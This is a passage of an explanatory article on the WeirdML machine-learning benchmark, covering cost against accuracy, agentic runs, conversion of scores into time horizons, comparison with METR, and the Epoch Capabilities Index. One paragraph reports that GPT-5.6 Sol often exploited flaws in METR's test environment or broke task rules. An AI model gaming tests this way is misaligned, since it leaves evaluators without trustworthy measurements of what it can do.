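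This also affects how we read the accuracy record, since part of the improvement may come from higher spending. When Gundlach and colleagues controlled for cost, the yearly improvement on the science questions fell by about half, but it did not change among the seven models that set records on that benchmark. Running the same regression on WeirdML's data would show how much of its trend remains at constant cost.

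### What more spending buys from one model

Comparing a single model at different effort settings removes the differences between models. GPT-5.4 scored 57.4% on WeirdML without thinking and 77.7% with it. This 20.3-point gain is about as large as the rise in the record score from June 2025 to February 2026. But thinking is expensive. Aigazine reported that GPT-5.4 averaged around 72,000 tokens per run, which made it about as costly as Claude Opus.

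Extra reasoning can improve scores much less once a model already reasons at length. GLM 5.2 gained only three points from nearly doubling its tokens. A model's score and cost should therefore come from the same effort setting. Combining the accuracy from a high setting with the cost from a low one would describe a combination that the model doesn't offer at any setting.

Another way to spend more is to let the model work as an agent. In the variant that *Agentic WeirdML* describes, the model can explore the training data, train networks and test ideas before it submits anything. It has up to 20 million tokens per task and the usual five submissions. Ihle tested two models on the same 17 tasks:

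| Model | Standard accuracy (%) | Agentic accuracy (%) | Standard cost per run | Agentic cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4 | 87.9 | $1.80 | $9.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9 | 88.3 | $2.60 | $5.30 |

Claude Opus 4.7 gained 11.5 points at about five times the cost, and GPT-5.5 gained about 3.4 points at about twice the cost. The cost per extra point was similar, roughly $0.60 for Claude Opus 4.7 and $0.80 for GPT-5.5. For both models, most of the gain came from reliability, and the remaining gap to the best known results was mostly in a few hard tasks. Some agentic submissions contained already trained models, which the rules allowed.

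Each model ran each task only twice. Opus 4.7 averaged 85.3% across all tasks in one set of runs and 90.5% in the other, so the 0.4-point difference between the two agents is not meaningful. The difference in cost is clearer. Switching from Opus 4.7 in the standard setup to GPT-5.5 would have added 8.5 points for an extra $0.80 per run, while running Opus 4.7 as an agent added three points more than that for an extra $7.20.

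## How to convert scores into time horizons and a capability index

A WeirdML score is hard to compare with anything else. How impressive an average accuracy of 70% is depends on which 17 tasks Ihle chose, what accuracy a script can get by guessing and how high the scores can go. It doesn't mean that a model can do 70% of machine-learning work, and scoring 70% on another benchmark may be much harder or easier.

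WeirdML scores can be converted to two more widely used scales. Ihle converted them into time horizons, which are lengths of human working time. Epoch AI combines them with results from other benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of general capability.

### How Ihle estimated time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. It describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works on it. METR developed the measure using tasks that people had actually attempted. Ihle could not afford to pay people to solve the WeirdML tasks, so the study in *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses language models to estimate the human times:

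1. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 each estimated how long the median AI researcher would need to reach 25%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 95% on each task. Their prompts included the task description and example scripts from across the range of scores.
2. Ihle turned each run into a pass or a fail at each of the five levels. A run that scored 77% passes at 25%, 50% and 70% and fails at 90% and 95%.
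3. Ihle paired each pass or fail with all four time estimates. One run therefore gives 20 data points, and the usual 85 runs give 1,700.
4. For each model, Ihle fitted a logistic curve, which falls from near 1 to near 0 as tasks get longer.
5. Ihle bootstrapped the confidence interval by resampling the 17 tasks instead of the runs and refitting the curve 5,000 times.

The curve can be written as:

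```
P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

t = estimated human time for the task and level
h = the model's time horizon
k = how steeply success falls as tasks get longer
```

When t equals h, the probability is one half. If k were 1, the model would succeed 75% of the time on tasks a third as long as its horizon, and 25% of the time on tasks three times as long.

Resampling whole tasks matters because the 1,700 data points are far from independent. Each run appears 20 times, and all runs on a task share its difficulty. An interval calculated as if the points were independent would be much too narrow.

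GPT-4's estimated horizon is 24 minutes, with a 95% interval from 4 to 51 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it is 37.7 hours, with an interval from 21.6 to 62.4 hours. A straight line through the logarithms of all ten record models' horizons gives a doubling time of 4.8 months [3.8, 5.8]. The two endpoints alone give nearly the same result:

```
37.7 hours           = 2,262 minutes
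2,262 / 24           = 94-fold growth
log2(94)             = 6.55 doublings
32 months / 6.55     = 4.9 months per doubling
```

This check depends heavily on GPT-4's time horizon. Using the ends of its interval, 4 and 51 minutes, gives doubling times of 3.5 and 5.9 months. The fit to ten models is less sensitive to an error in any one of them.

### Problems with the estimated times

The obvious weakness is that nobody timed a human on any of these tasks. The four language models' estimates also differed, sometimes by more than a factor of ten, with Opus 4.5's typically at the low end.

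Ihle estimated the times for three tasks before looking at the models' answers. Ihle's estimates were about a third of the models' at the 25% level and an eighth at 95%. Ihle is fairly sure that the models' estimates are too high at the hardest levels, at least on those three tasks, but less sure about the easy levels. To reach the hardest levels, a researcher with weeks to work could simulate more data, work out how the dataset was made or label examples by hand.

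Adjusting all the times to match Ihle's estimates lowers the horizons by a factor of 3 to 8. Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 37.7 hours to about 5 to 13 hours. Ihle advises putting little weight on the absolute values and more on the trend.

The trend holds up better, but the adjustment still raises the doubling time to 5.7 months [4.4, 6.8]. The error appears to grow with difficulty, and the hard levels matter most for strong models, so the adjustment lowers recent horizons more than old ones. If every estimate were too high by the same factor, the doubling time would not change.

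The method's main assumption is that tasks that take people equally long are about equally hard for a model. Ihle tested this by fitting GPT-5's results separately for the easy levels (25% and 50%), the middle level (70%) and the hard levels (90% and 95%). If the assumption held, all three fits would give about the same horizon, but the hard levels gave shorter horizons than the easy ones.

Some of this may be an artefact, since GPT-5 passed almost everything in one group and failed almost everything in another. But the effect also appears in the raw success rates, and Ihle would expect it even with real human times. One task might need a single clever idea and very little code, while another needs a lot of routine code and no special insight. Both could take a person a day, but a model would have a large advantage on the second. Using Ihle's own time estimates makes the mismatch worse, because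 they shorten the times most at the hard levels.

This makes the growth from 24 minutes to 37.7 hours harder to interpret. GPT-4's horizon depends mostly on whether it could reach the low levels, while Opus 4.6's depends much more on the high ones, so the trend compares somewhat different kinds of difficulty. If high scores are harder for models than the estimated times imply, the trend probably understates progress.

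### Comparison with METR's horizons

METR starts from human attempts where it can. For most tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays people to try them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the models work as agents with tools. The human baselines differ in several ways:

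| | METR | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| Source of human times | mostly timed attempts | estimates by four language models |
| Person | skilled professional, about 5 years' experience | median AI researcher |
| AI assistance for the person | allowed on some tasks | none |
| Person's resources | generally the same as the model's | greater than the model's |

AI assistance makes people faster, which lowers METR's horizons relative to Ihle's. The difference in the last row lowers Ihle's horizons instead. His imagined researcher can inspect the training data and run experiments on a local machine without a time limit, while the model has to submit its code blind. A researcher working under the model's restrictions would need longer, which would raise WeirdML's horizons.

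METR's estimated doubling time depends strongly on the period. METR (2026) estimated 196 days for models since 2019 and 89 days for models since 2024. WeirdML's data start in June 2023, so METR's trend since 2023 is the closest match. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the most recent figure for that trend as about 129 days, or 4.2 months, with an interval from 3.4 to 5.2 months. This interval overlaps with WeirdML's, which is 3.8 to 5.8 months.

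The horizons themselves agree less well:

| Model | WeirdML horizon | METR horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 24 minutes | about 3.5 minutes | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 14.5 hours | 3.6 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.7 hours | about 12 hours | 3 |

The comparison is approximate because METR tested the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4, not the June version. Its figure for GPT-5 also predates a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). Ihle's adjustment, which rests on one person's guesses about three tasks, brings WeirdML's horizons close to METR's, but Ihle thinks this is probably a coincidence.

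METR's data support Ihle's view that trends are more reliable than levels. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's results to include the uncertainty in human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used stronger people on harder tasks, which would bias the results. An error that changes with difficulty can alter the trend, and Ihle's three estimates suggest that WeirdML has such an error.

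METR cannot resolve the question for the newest models because its measurements become unreliable above 16 hours. Its enlarged task set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had completed timed attempts at only five of them. The other 26 use estimated times, so at this length METR partly shares WeirdML's problem of relying on estimates.

Cheating makes time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often exploited flaws in the test environment or broke the rules of the task. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if these attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

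In November 2026 METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and found that models were still weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. A program scores every WeirdML submission, so the benchmark has no tasks like this, and its time horizons can't be assumed to apply to research in general.

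### How the capability index works

The ECI does not use how long tasks take humans. It assumes that each model has a single capability level and each benchmark a single difficulty level, much as chess players and chess puzzles can both have ratings. This puts models and benchmarks on the same scale, even if no model has taken every test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* because most benchmarks reach their limit too quickly to show long trends.

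Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

```
expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

C = the model's capability (its ECI)
D = the benchmark's difficulty
α = the benchmark's slope
```

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The slope controls how quickly the expected score rises as capability increases. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes jointly from the scores, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only the differences between values on this scale are meaningful.

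For WeirdML, the difficulty is 145.4 and the slope is about 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above the difficulty, and 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.37, which gives an expected score of 59%. Epoch AI compares WeirdML with ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual reasoning puzzles that has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.21. On ARC-AGI, the same model's expected score is 72%. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

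WeirdML's main contribution is its shallow slope, which means it can help rank models over a much wider range of capability than a steep benchmark can. However, it separates similar models less sharply.

It is tempting to run the formula backwards and turn a single WeirdML score into an ECI. This works poorly, as we can see by comparing the expected scores with real ones. The ECI values below come from Epoch AI's September 2026 data:

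| Model | ECI | Expected WeirdML score (%) | Actual score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 142.7 | 45 | about 43 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 146.1 | 51 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 65 | 72.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 68 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 74 | 84.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 80 | 87.8 to 91.9 |

The four newest models in the table all scored well above the curve. Using the curve to convert Fable 5's accuracy into an ECI would give 170 to 176, far above its actual 162.5. This may be because guessing keeps weak models' scores from falling very low, which would make the fitted slope too shallow for strong models. Whatever the cause, a WeirdML score is better treated as one piece of evidence about a model's ECI than as a substitute for it.

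### What happens to WeirdML's contribution near the top

As expected scores approach 100%, the curve flattens and a given difference in capability produces a smaller difference in accuracy. Epoch AI's model also assumes less noise near the top, but the noise shrinks more slowly than the differences do. The information that a score carries about capability is then roughly proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the expected score:

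| Expected score (%) | Accuracy points per ECI point | Information relative to a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.0 | 100% |
| 80 | 1.3 | 64% |
| 92 | 0.6 | 29% |
| 98 | 0.2 | 8% |

WeirdML therefore loses influence gradually, and the ranking of the best models depends more on harder benchmarks. A model gets an ECI only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90% after Epoch AI normalises them. If Fable 5's score of 91.9% is still above 90% after normalisation, it would not count towards those four, but Epoch AI would still use it in the fit.

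### Whether progress accelerated in 2024

The ECI and METR's horizons both suggest that AI progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best ECI rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons, starting in October 2024. The September 2026 data divide the models by type instead of date, and show a rise of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models.

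Ihle saw no such bend in WeirdML's horizons, but pointed out that only a few of the models came before the supposed change. Epoch AI reached a similar result in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It built a separate index from WeirdML's individual results, adjusting for guessing and for the highest achievable score on each task. It then fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted later models. A single straight line worked best for WeirdML. For the ECI, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks, two lines worked best, with a jump at the first reasoning models and growth two to three times as fast afterwards.

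Ihle's horizons do contain the jump, but not the faster growth:

| Models compared | Months | Growth in horizon | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12 | 4.8-fold | 5.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-preview | 3 | 3.3-fold | 1.8 |
| o1-preview to Claude Opus 4.6 | 17 | 6.1-fold | 6.5 |

If anything, growth was slightly slower among reasoning models than among earlier ones. But the first row is very uncertain. Even if Claude 3.5 Sonnet's horizon were exactly right, the ends of GPT-4's interval would give a doubling time before o1-preview of anywhere from 2.5 to 10 months, a range wide enough that a real acceleration could easily go undetected on WeirdML.

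Epoch AI suggests that the gains from recent training may also not have carried over to WeirdML. Companies have made heavy use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, but they have not focused it on working with five blind attempts and no tools. Results from the agentic variant only partly fit this explanation, since Claude Opus 4.7 gained much more from it than GPT-5.5 did.

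Some of the acceleration in METR's data may come from the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that METR tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for models than those that take 2 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's horizons crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4o in May 2024, at about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, at about an hour, the same period in which Epoch AI found the acceleration. This would not explain the change in the ECI, which doesn't use human times.

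The conversion between the two scales also changed over time. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's horizon. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, WeirdML's horizons doubled 6.6 times while the ECI rose 33 points, which gives the same average. But each doubling corresponded to about 3.5 ECI points up to o1-preview and about 7.4 after it, so a fixed conversion rate would give the wrong horizons for both periods.

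### Why agreement with the ECI is weak confirmation

The ECI uses Ihle's own WeirdML scores, so the two are not independent evidence of rapid progress. If a faulty test set inflated a model's WeirdML score, its ECI would rise too, and the two would seem to confirm each other.

WeirdML's direct effect on the ECI is usually small because, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index used 41 benchmarks by mid-2026. The effect is larger for models with few results, and WeirdML could be a quarter of the evidence for a model with the minimum of four usable scores. Epoch AI has published the code for the ECI, so anyone who wants a fairer comparison could recalculate the index without WeirdML and compare the result with WeirdML's own trend.

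Including WeirdML in the ECI makes their trends more similar, so it cannot explain why they disagree about acceleration. METR's time horizons are a better check on WeirdML than the ECI is, because they use different tasks and, for the shorter tasks, mostly completion times measured from real people.
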